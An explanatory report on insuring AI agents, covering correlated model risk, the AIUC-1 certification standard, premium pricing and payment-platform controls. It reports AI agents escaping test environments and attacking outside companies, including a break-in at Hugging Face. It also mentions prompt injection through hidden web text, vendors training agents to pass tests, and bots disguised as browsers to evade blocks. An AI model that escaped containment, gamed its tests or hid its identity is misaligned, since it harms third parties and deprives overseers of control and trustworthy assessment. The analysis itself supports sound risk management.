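A payment cap at one shop doesn't remove an insurer's fear that thousands of agents will fail together. Agents run on general-purpose "foundation models", and a defect in one model could produce a correlated loss, in which many policyholders suffer losses from the same failure. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the enterprise market for access to these models. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, but few people dispute that the market is concentrated.

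Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. It expects 100 losses a year, costing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the total will fall between about $8 million and $12 million in 19 years out of 20, so the insurer can set a premium with some confidence. But if 3,000 of the firms use the same model and a faulty update costs each of them $100,000 in the same week, the insurer owes $300 million, equal to thirty years of expected losses.

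Reinsurers normally help insurers through bad years by spreading losses across many of them, but this is less useful if those insurers' clients all depend on the same model. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers can't afford a model provider's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. CSIS wants the government to share the cost of the most extreme cases.

This sets AI apart from cyber risk less than CSIS argues. CSIS says a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software, but cyber insurers already face correlated losses. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, and one estimate cited by Trout and colleagues put direct losses at $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 alone. Still, a model that makes decisions in thousands of companies could fail in less obvious ways than a computer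 that won't start.

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers should exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, at least for now, because no policyholder can control those failures. This would protect the insurer but remove much of what the retailer wants to insure. It would also be hard to apply. If the agent pays an invoice twice, the cause could be the model, the integrator's instructions or a badly labelled file, and nobody could tell which without detailed logs. The retailer couldn't expect to recover much from the model provider either. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

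However, policyholders can control to some extent how much a model failure costs. No firm could have prevented the faulty update, but if each of the 3,000 firms had capped its agent's payments at $5,000 a day and noticed the problem within a day, the insurer would owe at most $15 million instead of $300 million. This seems a better reason for insurers to insist on payment caps than anything in a single retailer's claims history.

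### Cyber insurers after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had attacked outside companies during tests. The incidents caused no reported damage, but they raised the question of whether an AI agent counts as an attacker under a cyber insurance policy.

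Insurers mostly responded to AI agents by clarifying their policy wording, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), which draws on eight executives and analysts. MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies. QBE said its cyber policy still covers the loss if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said it was developing new cover.

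CSIS gives a gloomier account, describing the market's reaction as "once again exclusion". Its main evidence is ISO's work on exclusions for agents. But ISO confirmed that work on July 10, eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible for the break-in, so the work can't have been a reaction to the news. Some executives did tell Claims Journal that parts of the industry were discussing narrower exclusions, including one for cases where a single model causes losses at many organisations. Insurers may also decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event.

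The second possibility matters more to the retailer. Cyber policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in. An agent that refunds several thousand customers by mistake may not count as one, because it is using access the retailer gave it. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance specialist Armilla, calls losses without a conventional attacker "the harder cases". He sells a policy for them, but the problem is real. CSIS mentions advice to security officers to check how their policies define a "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors may not cover an agent. Crime policies can have a similar weakness, since cover for payment fraud often assumes that a criminal has tricked a person. The retailer could therefore have no cover for the refunds even if none of its policies contains an exclusion.

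### What insurance brokers do

An insurance broker should notice this gap before the retailer's agent does any damage. The broker, usually paid a commission on the premium, compares the client's policies, warns about gaps, and asks insurers to change their wording. For example, the broker might persuade an insurer to replace an exclusion for any alleged use of AI with one that applies only to certain systems, or to state that "user" includes an authorised agent.

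Brokers work in a market without common terms for AI cover. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes insurers as split, and says policies that neither include nor exclude AI explicitly are likely to lead to disputed claims. John Doyle, the head of the broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money when clients buy cover, so it would prefer narrower exclusions, but its clients would too. In July, Aon launched a tool for assessing clients' AI risks (Aon, 2026). Brokers could reduce the information asymmetry that worries the Geneva Association by passing such assessments on to insurers.

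The broker also chooses which insurers see the risk, and this can weaken safety requirements. Suppose one insurer excludes the retailer's agent, a second will cover it after a test with forged invoices, and a third uses an old form and asks nothing. A careful broker would recommend the second, because the third might dispute a claim. But the third is quicker and probably cheaper, and a client in a hurry may insist on it. The broker can explain what the retailer would gain from an insurer that asks for a clerk, but it can't make the retailer keep its clerk. The broker's argument will get easier to make as silent policies disappear.

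### Have exclusions slowed any deployment?

CSIS argues that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, because for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. One of its examples is the American and European sanctions that cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012, when Iran's exports fell sharply. But nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so a tanker without it can't unload, whereas nobody checks a retailer's insurance before its AI agent sends a refund. The comparison works better for companies that sell AI services to other businesses, since corporate customers often demand proof of insurance from suppliers.

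CSIS does not identify a deployment that a company cancelled or postponed because of an exclusion, and the surveys don't show that this happened either. The 60% of business leaders who said they had slowed their use of AI were worried about errors and malfunctions, which is a reason to want insurance but doesn't show that a lack of it slowed them. In a 2026 McKinsey survey cited in TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises*, nearly two thirds of respondents named security and risk concerns as the main barrier to scaling agents. Those concerns could include a lack of insurance, but they could equally be about prompt injection.

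The Geneva Association found that over 90% of firms would value cover for generative AI and more than two thirds would pay at least 10% extra for it. It calls this willingness to pay surprisingly high and advises caution. People often say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do. A contributor from the insurer Tokio Marine reports that some Japanese firms may avoid high-risk uses of generative AI even when insurance is available, because they prefer to see what their peers do first.

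Trout and colleagues report possible damage of about $200 billion in lost American output over ten years. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company calculated this figure by lowering the US preparedness score in the International Monetary Fund's forecast of the gains from AI. The calculation assumes that poor insurance would reduce preparedness, so it isn't evidence that exclusions slow anyone down.

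AI adoption has continued so far. Aon's *AI Risk 2026* reports that 88% of organisations used AI in 2025, up from 78% a year earlier, but most of that growth came before the standard exclusions took effect. McKinsey's own figures for agents are more useful because they run to mid-2026. They show rapid growth among large organisations but almost none among smaller ones. Exclusions clearly didn't stop the large firms. They might have held back some of the smaller ones, which are less able to bear their own losses, but a shortage of programmers might also explain the lack of growth there.

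An exclusion also can't deter a company that hasn't noticed it. If most clients have not checked their policies, as Lucas says, many will learn of an exclusion only when an insurer refuses a claim. Any effect on deployment could therefore come late and suddenly, after a few well-publicised refusals.

Researchers could test the claim by comparing similar firms whose insurers did and did not add an exclusion at renewal, and checking which gave their agents more autonomy over the following year. The approval figures from Florida, Connecticut and Maryland would not be enough, since those states may have received more requests. Regulators would have to ask insurers how many policies contain the exclusions.

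## How does a safety standard tied to insurance work for AI agents?

An insurer that wants to cover AI agents has to tell careful deployments from careless ones, and it has almost no claims to learn from. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) proposes to use tests to tell them apart. It publishes a safety standard for agents, AIUC-1, certifies the agents that meet it, and arranges insurance for them. Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. AIUC's model resembles that of Underwriters Laboratories, except that Underwriters Laboratories never sold insurance itself.

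### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 has six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* counts 49 controls in the January 2026 version, and AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The reliability controls matter most for the retailer whose agent pays suppliers, because they cover tool calls, which are commands an agent sends to other software, such as an order to make a payment.

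One of these controls requires safeguards that stop tool calls from taking unauthorised actions, reaching restricted information or making decisions beyond their intended scope, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. At the retailer, this could mean blocking payments to any bank account that the finance department has not approved. A related control, D004, requires the vendor to hire outside experts to test the tool calls at least every three months. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* says an auditor would expect a report with the risks tested, the method, the findings and deadlines for fixing any faults.

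Another control, D001, calls for specific safeguards against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), such as a filter that checks the agent's answers against source documents. ISO 42001, an older international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucinations. Trout and colleagues compare four standards and frameworks and find that only AIUC-1 makes certification depend on test scores. They liken this to measuring a car's braking distance instead of checking that it has brakes. Three of the co-authors disclose that they work for AIUC, but readers can easily check the difference in the published standards.

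Certification involves an audit and technical tests. An auditor reviews the vendor's policies and, according to the audit firm Sensiba, its production code, configuration and logs. Schellman was the first authorised auditor, and the British standards body BSI now audits operational controls too, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC runs the technical tests, trying to make the agent misbehave. The process takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. The certificate lasts a year, but only if the vendor repeats the technical tests at least every three months.

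An applicant can fail because a mandatory control is missing or because its agent scores below the required benchmark. D004 sets no maximum number of failed tool calls, so the pass mark depends on the tests that AIUC runs. Trout and colleagues recommend two rounds of auditing, with time to fix faults in between. They also recommend raising premiums or refusing renewal for policyholders that leave the faults in place.

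### From certificate to cover

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, is still the clearest public example of a certificate leading to an insurance policy. It announced both in February 2026. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), traditional insurers back the policy, which covers financial losses from hallucinations as well as data leaks.

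A company with the certificate can buy insurance, but the certificate doesn't include it. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) describes AIUC-1 as a voluntary standard that a company can pair with insurance. AIUC has advertised cover for losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. ElevenLabs may have bought much less than this maximum.

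Other insurers that explicitly cover AI take different approaches. Munich Re's performance guarantee would suit a retailer that can specify an acceptable error rate, such as at most one wrong refund in a thousand. Beazley confirmed in September that its cyber insurance covers AI's part in cyberattacks and the resulting losses, according to Beinsure's *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (2026). This would help the retailer if criminals hijacked its agent, but probably not if the agent misread the returns policy. AIUC mainly insures the vendor that sells the agent, though Insurance Journal (2025) reported that AIUC's liability cover extends to the vendor's customers.

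Neely, an adviser on AI governance, reports in *AIUC $40m* (2026) that AIUC has since raised $40 million. He argues that nobody can deploy an agent that insurers won't cover. That may be true of vendors whose customers demand proof of insurance, but not of the retailer.

### Pricing an agent with no claims history

Trout and colleagues turn their idea of using test scores in place of past claims into a pricing formula:

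Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

- **Severity** is the cost of a typical incident. Insurers can estimate it from similar mistakes by people, since a payment to a fraudster costs the same whoever sends it. Red teaming, in which testers attack the agent, indicates how bad the worst cases could be.
- **Probability** is the chance of an incident each time the agent is used. It comes from trials on realistic tasks.
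- **Exposure** is the amount of use, ideally measured directly and not guessed from the company's revenue.
- **System** adjusts for features whose effect is hard to measure, such as the type of defence against prompt injection. Some defences keep untrusted text away from the agent's commands by design, while others only try to recognise an attack.
- **Sector** raises the price where mistakes are more expensive, as in finance.
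- **Accumulation** is an extra charge for correlated loss.

The formula is a sketch, and no insurer has published prices based on it. The accumulation term is also a weakness. It multiplies all the others, so the charge for correlated loss is smaller for an agent that does well in tests, even if that agent runs on the same model as everyone else's and a bad update would affect it just as much.

### What a spending limit would save

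Suppose, using invented numbers, that the retailer's agent pays 20,000 supplier invoices a year. In trials, about 1 payment in 10,000 goes to the wrong place and can't be recovered, at an average cost of $20,000. The expected loss is therefore two incidents a year, or $40,000. The insurer multiplies this by 0.9 because retail is a fairly safe sector and by 1.25 for correlated loss, which gives $45,000. It also needs 30% of the premium for expenses and profit, so the premium is about $64,300.

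The retailer is considering two safeguards. The first is a spending limit, which would stop the agent from paying invoices above $10,000 and leave those to the finance department. This would cut the average loss to $6,000 and cost $3,000 a year in staff time. The second is human approval, which would require a clerk to check every payment. Each check would take two minutes and cost $1 in wages, and the checks would catch 60% of the mistakes.

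| Safeguards | Expected loss | Premium | Cost of safeguards | Premium plus safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $40,000 | $64,300 | $0 | $64,300 |
| Spending limit | $12,000 | $19,300 | $3,000 | $22,300 |
| Human approval | $16,000 | $25,700 | $20,000 | $45,700 |
| Both | $4,800 | $7,700 | $23,000 | $30,700 |

The system factor stays at 1 throughout, because the safeguards already lower the severity and probability and a further discount would count them twice.

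Either safeguard on its own saves the retailer more in premium than it costs. But once the limit is in place, adding the clerk saves only $11,600 in premium and costs $20,000. A retailer that looks only at the total cost would install the limit and drop the clerk, as its managers already wanted to do. To keep a person involved, the insurer would have to require something cheaper than checking every payment. The clerk would save more than he costs if he checked fewer than about 11,600 of the 20,000 invoices and still caught the same share of mistakes. That seems achievable if the agent sends him the invoices with new suppliers, changed bank details or unusually large amounts.

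Real discounts are much smaller than those in the table. Trout and colleagues cite reductions of up to 25% for good security in cyber insurance and up to about 40% after engineering inspections in nuclear insurance. A 25% discount on $64,300 would save the retailer about $16,100, which easily covers the cost of the limit but not the cost of both safeguards.

The example also helps explain why AIUC certifies vendors. If each round of testing cost $5,000, testing four times a year would cost more than the retailer's whole premium with the spending limit in place. A vendor can spread that cost across a thousand customers. But the vendor's certificate can't show whether the retailer has set a limit or kept its clerk, and in the example those two choices change the premium more than eightfold.

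Trout and colleagues expect data from model providers and cloud companies to fill some of this gap later. An insurer could see which version of a model the agent uses, how often it calls the payment tool, whether the provider's content filters are on and how often they block a request. It could then notice before the annual renewal that an agent had started giving financial advice or had doubled its payments. To check on the clerk, the insurer would still need the retailer's payment logs, and retailers may be as reluctant to share them as cyber customers were to share their security data.

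Trout and colleagues cite cyber insurers as evidence that such monitoring works. The quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios had ratios 29% lower than the market's on average, and the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened during the ransomware surge. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the insurers are grouped by their loss ratios. The best group would beat the average even if the differences were pure luck, and a surge in claims would tend to widen the gap too. It is more persuasive that specialist insurers known for working closely with their clients, such as Beazley, also report low loss ratios.

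### Do good scores mean fewer losses?

The retailer's premium depends heavily on the estimate that 1 payment in 10,000 goes wrong, and such a low rate is hard to measure. Suppose the agent handled 5,835 simulated invoices without a mistake, matching the number of tests in ElevenLabs's certification. By the usual statistical rule, the insurer could be 95% confident only that the true error rate was below about 1 in 1,950, and a rate that high would make the premium five times as large. To be equally confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 tests with no failures. ElevenLabs's tests were also spread over 14 categories, an average of about 417 each.

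Running 30,000 simulated invoices is affordable, but making them resemble next year's invoices is harder because fraudsters will try new tricks once the old ones stop working. Vendors will also learn what the tests contain and may train their agents to pass them, so scores could rise without any fall in losses. AIUC's quarterly revisions help with both problems, but they make scores from different quarters harder to compare, and an insurer needs comparable scores to find out whether the scores predict claims.

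Trout and colleagues consider general benchmarks currently useful for sorting applicants but less useful for pricing a particular deployment. For pricing, they prefer tests on the tasks the agent will perform. They also argue that actuarial tables would do worse than test scores, because an average over last year's agents conceals large differences between systems. That seems right, since an insurer would probably learn more about the retailer's agent from even a rough test than from the retailer's revenue.

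A certificate can also go out of date between tests. If the vendor switches to a new model the day after a quarterly test, the retailer's agent could pay 5,000 invoices before anyone tests it again. Even a better model can break an agent built around the old one. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to check which model versions the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

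An insurer could go further and make cover conditional on repeating the payment tests before a new model goes live. This might take an afternoon for an agent with a narrow task, but it would be much harder for a general-purpose assistant with hundreds of uses. A spending limit doesn't have this problem, because the payment system enforces it whichever model sends the request.

### Writing the standard and selling the cover

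AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most serious question about AIUC-1, and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. The closest precedent Zeltser finds is credit rating. Rating agencies earn their fees from the same companies whose bonds they grade, which helps to explain why so many grades were too generous in the years before the 2008 crash. TBPN Digest names the ratings issued by the credit rating agency Moody's as one of the models for AIUC's standard.

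AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because the company would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. A rating agency, by contrast, lost nothing directly when a bond it had rated highly defaulted. Trout and colleagues make a similar case for insurers in general. They cite an estimate that more than 500 firms sell AI assurance in Britain, few if any of them nationally accredited to do so, and argue that such firms don't have enough money at stake in the risks they assess.

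AIUC's incentive to keep its safety standard strict depends on who pays the claims. Established insurers back its policies. Suppose one of them pays a $1 million claim on a policy that earned AIUC a $20,000 commission. Unless their contract makes AIUC share the loss, AIUC keeps its commission and suffers only if the insurer becomes stricter or leaves. Insurers do leave partners that send them bad risks, but they may need several years of claims to recognise such a partner, and a start-up has to show its investors growth sooner than that.

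The founders' argument is also weaker for vendors that get the certificate but don't buy the insurance, because AIUC then risks its reputation but has no claims to pay. If most certificates go to such vendors, AIUC will resemble a rating agency fairly closely.

Ben Mann's investment creates a smaller conflict of interest. AIUC-1 has no controls for model providers such as Anthropic, which Mann co-founded. An innocent explanation is that a vendor building on someone else's model can't change how the provider trains it.

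None of this shows that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed. The insurers behind its policies could reduce the conflict by repeating a sample of the tests, or by asking an independent body, perhaps a state-licensed verifier, to set the pass marks. Publishing how many applicants fail would also help.

### Choosing what the auditor sees

AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products to certify, and with which tools and data. Zeltser warns that a certificate may therefore not cover what a customer actually uses. For example, a vendor could certify a customer-service agent that looks up orders and explains the returns policy. A retailer buys the product, and its integrator connects it to the payment system. The certificate is genuine, but nobody has tested whether the agent would pay a forged invoice.

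The vendor also chooses its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used report on how a service company protects its customers' data. Some controls in AIUC-1's safety and society areas require judgment, and a vendor can satisfy them with documents alone.

Vendors have a reasonable excuse for a narrow scope, because they can't test every combination of tools that customers might connect. Trout and colleagues accept that certification is only a baseline. They point out that a certified agent that trades shares is a very different risk from one that summarises documents for a law firm, so the underwriter still has to examine each deployment. The insurer could also cover only the tools the auditor examined. A vendor whose customers wanted cover for payments would then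 have a reason to have the payment tool audited. The retailer would need to read the certificate's scope before the integrator makes the connection, and its broker is probably the person most likely to remind it.

### Incidents among certified agents

There seem to be no public data yet showing that certified agents cause fewer incidents than uncertified ones. Trout and colleagues describe an AIUC analysis of frontier AI as a whole. From 2023 to 2025, AIUC's index of incidents roughly doubled each year while its index of usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The trend also can't be due to AIUC-1, which appeared only in 2025.

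If 5% of uncertified agents had a serious incident in a year and certification halved that rate, a simple comparison would need about 900 certified and 900 uncertified agents to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even then, certification might not explain the whole difference, because the vendors that apply for a certificate are probably the more careful ones, just as the mill owners who joined the factory mutuals were.

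AIUC seems to recognise that the evidence is missing. In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, it asks for incident records that show which control prevented or limited a loss. AIUC and its partner insurers could start with their own files, which hold test scores for every agent they certify and will include claims on those they insure. They could check whether agents that barely passed cost more in claims than agents that passed easily. This would avoid the problem of comparing careful vendors with careless ones, since all the agents would have gone through the same process.

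## Can platforms set the terms on which AI agents act?

An insurer usually learns about a bad payment after the agent has made it. A bank, payment network or online shop handles the payment, so it can refuse it before any money moves. It can also refuse all dealings with an agent it doesn't trust. To do either, the platform must know that it is dealing with an agent, and the law must allow it to act on that knowledge.

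### One purchase under Visa's scheme

Websites have traditionally recognised bots by the name their software gives and the internet address they connect from, but a bot can fake both. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen of Cloudflare, describes how Visa and Mastercard use digital signatures instead. Cloudflare screens traffic for websites and checks the signatures in these schemes. Visa announced its version, the Trusted Agent Protocol, in October 2025.

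Suppose the retailer's office manager asks a shopping agent to buy till rolls for all forty shops, for at most $300. The purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent's developer has already registered it with Visa. The developer holds a secret key, and Visa lists the matching public key in a directory. Only the secret key can produce the agent's signature, but anyone can check it with the public key.
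2. The agent opens a stationery shop's website and sends a signed request. The request includes an expiry time (one hour later in Cloudflare's example), a number that the agent uses only once, and a tag saying that it wants to browse.
3. Cloudflare, acting for the shop, fetches the public key, checks the time, the number and the tag, and verifies the signature. A fraudster who copied the request and sent it again would fail, because Cloudflare has already seen the number.
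4. The agent finds the rolls for $260 and sends a second signed request, this time with a tag for paying. The shop can link the agent to a known customer and tell it how to pay, for example with a token that stands in for the card number.
5. The shop accepts the order or refuses it. It might let agents browse but not buy.

According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, a valid signature shows that a request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. The first two follow from the mathematics of the signature, but the third depends on how carefully Visa chooses which agents to register. The signature also can't show that the agent is doing what its customer wanted, because an agent tricked by hidden text on a web page into ordering 4,000 rolls will still sign the order.

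### Limits, logs and revocation

None of Cloudflare's checks involves the $300 limit. Enforcing it requires someone who can see the amount and refuse the payment, usually the bank that issued the card. Visa and Mastercard both announced card tokens for agents in April 2025 and said cardholders would control what an agent could buy with the tokens. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, the customer instead signs an instruction that can include a maximum price, and the other parties to the payment can check it.

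The same kinds of control would suit the agent that pays the retailer's suppliers:

| Control | Possible setting | What it would not stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | The agent logs in under its own name, not the clerk's | A hijacked agent, which still has the right name |
| Narrow permissions | It can pay approved suppliers but can't add one or change bank details | Paying a real supplier twice |
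| Transaction limits | $10,000 per invoice and $50,000 a day | Many small mistakes |
| Logs | The system records each payment, the invoice behind it and any approval | Any mistake, though logs help to explain it later |
| Revocation | The retailer or its bank can cancel the agent's access at once | Payments it has already sent |

A retailer should never give an AI agent a clerk's password. The password lets the agent do everything the clerk can do, and the retailer can't revoke the agent's access without also locking out the clerk. An access token can grant fewer permissions and expire automatically. Securities brokers already apply similar limits to automated orders.

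Revocation can be delayed because Cloudflare keeps copies of the public keys it has fetched. If Visa removed a rogue agent from its directory, the agent might keep passing the checks until Cloudflare updated its copy. The one-hour expiry would not prevent this, because the agent could sign new requests.

### What app directories check

Some platforms review software before an agent can use it. AI companies run directories of connectors, which link a model to another service such as an accounting program. In 2025, Anthropic's directory policy barred connectors that transfer money or carry out financial transactions for users. OpenAI's rules for apps inside ChatGPT required developers to label tools that change something rather than only read data, and barred apps from collecting card numbers.

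These rules are useful, but they mostly concern the connector. A reviewer can confirm that a payment tool has the right label without learning whether the retailer's agent would use it to pay a forged invoice. An integrator can also build a private connector to the retailer's payment system and never submit it to a directory.

A marketplace that hardly reviews submissions can let in many more malicious ones. In early 2026, almost anyone could publish add-ons to the marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. When the security company Koi examined 2,857 of them, it found that 341 were malicious.

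### The card industry's data standard

Card networks have imposed a safety rule on shops before. In 2004 Visa, Mastercard and three other networks agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which sets out how businesses must protect card numbers, for example by encrypting them and restricting who can see them. No US federal law requires shops in general to follow it. If a shop doesn't comply, the networks fine the bank that processes its card payments, and the bank passes the fine on under its contract with the shop. The bank can also stop processing the shop's payments, which few shops would survive.

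Visa's threat to fine banks worked on large merchants. By the end of 2007, Visa counted more than three quarters of its largest American merchants as compliant, up from a minority a year earlier. Small shops mostly report their own compliance through a questionnaire, so it is harder to judge.

But many companies did not stay compliant. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that 55% of the organisations it checked between annual assessments were fully compliant in 2016, 28% in 2019 and 43% in 2020. Target passed its assessment in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing some 40 million card numbers from it.

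Visa said in 2009 that no breached company had been complying with the standard at the time of its breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems, because an investigator who looks for a missed requirement after a breach will usually find one. A fairer test would compare breach rates at similar companies that did and did not comply, but there is little evidence of that kind. The standard has probably prevented some thefts, though the number is unknown.

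The card networks had a clearer success when they changed who pays for fraud. From October 2015, American shops that could not read chip cards generally had to cover losses from counterfeit cards. By late 2018, Visa reported a 76% fall in counterfeit fraud at shops that had installed chip readers. Some criminals moved to online fraud, where the chip doesn't help.

A spending limit for agents should be easier to enforce than the data standard, because a card network sees the amount of every payment and can refuse one that is too large without waiting for an annual assessment. It can't see whether a shop has encrypted its hard disks or whether the clerk still reads the invoices, so a rule requiring human approval would probably lapse between assessments, as encryption did.

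The card networks' own interests would also shape the rules. Stolen card numbers cost banks money, which gave the networks a strong reason to write the standard. They have a similar reason to prevent disputed purchases by agents, but much less reason to care if an agent leaks a customer's address or buys something dangerous with a valid card.

### Agents that look like people

A platform can't enforce its rules for agents on an agent it mistakes for a person. Websites usually try to turn bots away with a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages bots should not visit. Amazon has used it against several of OpenAI's bots, but EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the file isn't legally binding and that bots can ignore it.

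Some AI companies apparently ignore the terms that websites set for bots. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that it had set up new websites, told all bots to stay out, and then asked Perplexity, an AI search company, about their contents. Perplexity answered with details from the sites. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bot, the company used an undeclared one posing as the Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed this and said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells protection against bots, but the test is simple enough for others to repeat.

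Most of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied had no documented practice of telling websites or people that they were AI, and some were designed to get past anti-bot protection.

An agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Visa's scheme gives developers a reason to identify their agents anyway. Cloudflare plans a setting that would let a shop admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard while still blocking most other bots. If many shops use it, agents that hide will lose sales to agents that register. If most shops block registered agents too, developers will have little reason to register.

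### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important American court case on this question began when Amazon tried to keep out Perplexity's web browser, Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop inside a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Its complaint compared Perplexity to an intruder who uses code instead of a lockpick, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*.

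On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if it had the customer's. The courts suspended the order during the appeal, so it never took effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order.

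The appeals court focused on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. To break the federal law, a person must intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and the court took "access" to mean entering the system. It then looked at how the Assistant works. As Wilson Sonsini explains, Comet runs on the customer's own computer, where the Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers reply with instructions, such as what to click next. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that this account came from a brief supporting Perplexity, but the judges found it consistent with both companies' descriptions.

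Amazon argued that Perplexity played an active part, because its servers sent the Assistant instructions. The court answered that sending instructions is not the same as entering. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the law applies to people and companies and the Assistant is a tool. The court therefore saw the customer, who has an account and uses the Assistant to shop, as the one entering. The law also carries criminal penalties, and the judges were wary that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution. The claim under Californian law failed for similar reasons.

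An earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures, had the opposite outcome. There, the defendant's own systems caused messages to go out directly on Facebook's platform. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* concludes that an AI company could still break the hacking laws if its servers contact a website directly or if it exercises more control over its agent. In Amazon's case, the court also found the company's evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing.

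The decision is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not creating a new legal regime for agents. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under contract or tort law, and according to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The decision also does not require Amazon to let any agent in.

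Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August decision, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of wrongly telling the appeals court that its servers do not contact Amazon's directly. If Amazon could show that they do, the main reason for the August decision would no longer hold.

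The decision may make AI agents harder for websites to recognise. Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their servers and the websites their agents use. Developers who follow this advice will run agents through the customer's own browser and internet connection, where they are hardest to tell from the customer. An agent run from a data centre is easier to recognise but carries more legal risk.

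Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's analysis, asks whether Amazon could also bring claims against the people who use agents after this decision. Amazon probably won't sue shoppers over small purchases, but it could close their accounts, and a business that depends on Amazon would take that threat seriously.

### Safety or advertising?

On 20 September, Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon said that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. It also said that Muse copies account data and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords or payment methods.

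The first three complaints would worry any bank, but the fourth is about how Amazon sells things. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Amazon sold more than $50 billion of advertising in 2024, and an agent looking for the cheapest till rolls has no reason to look at adverts. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, and Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported in May that it would appear by default when customers searched.

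Perplexity made this argument in court, saying that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with adverts (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon disputed this and said it was concerned about a worse shopping experience, FindLaw reports. Each company has an obvious interest in its own account, and both could be partly right.

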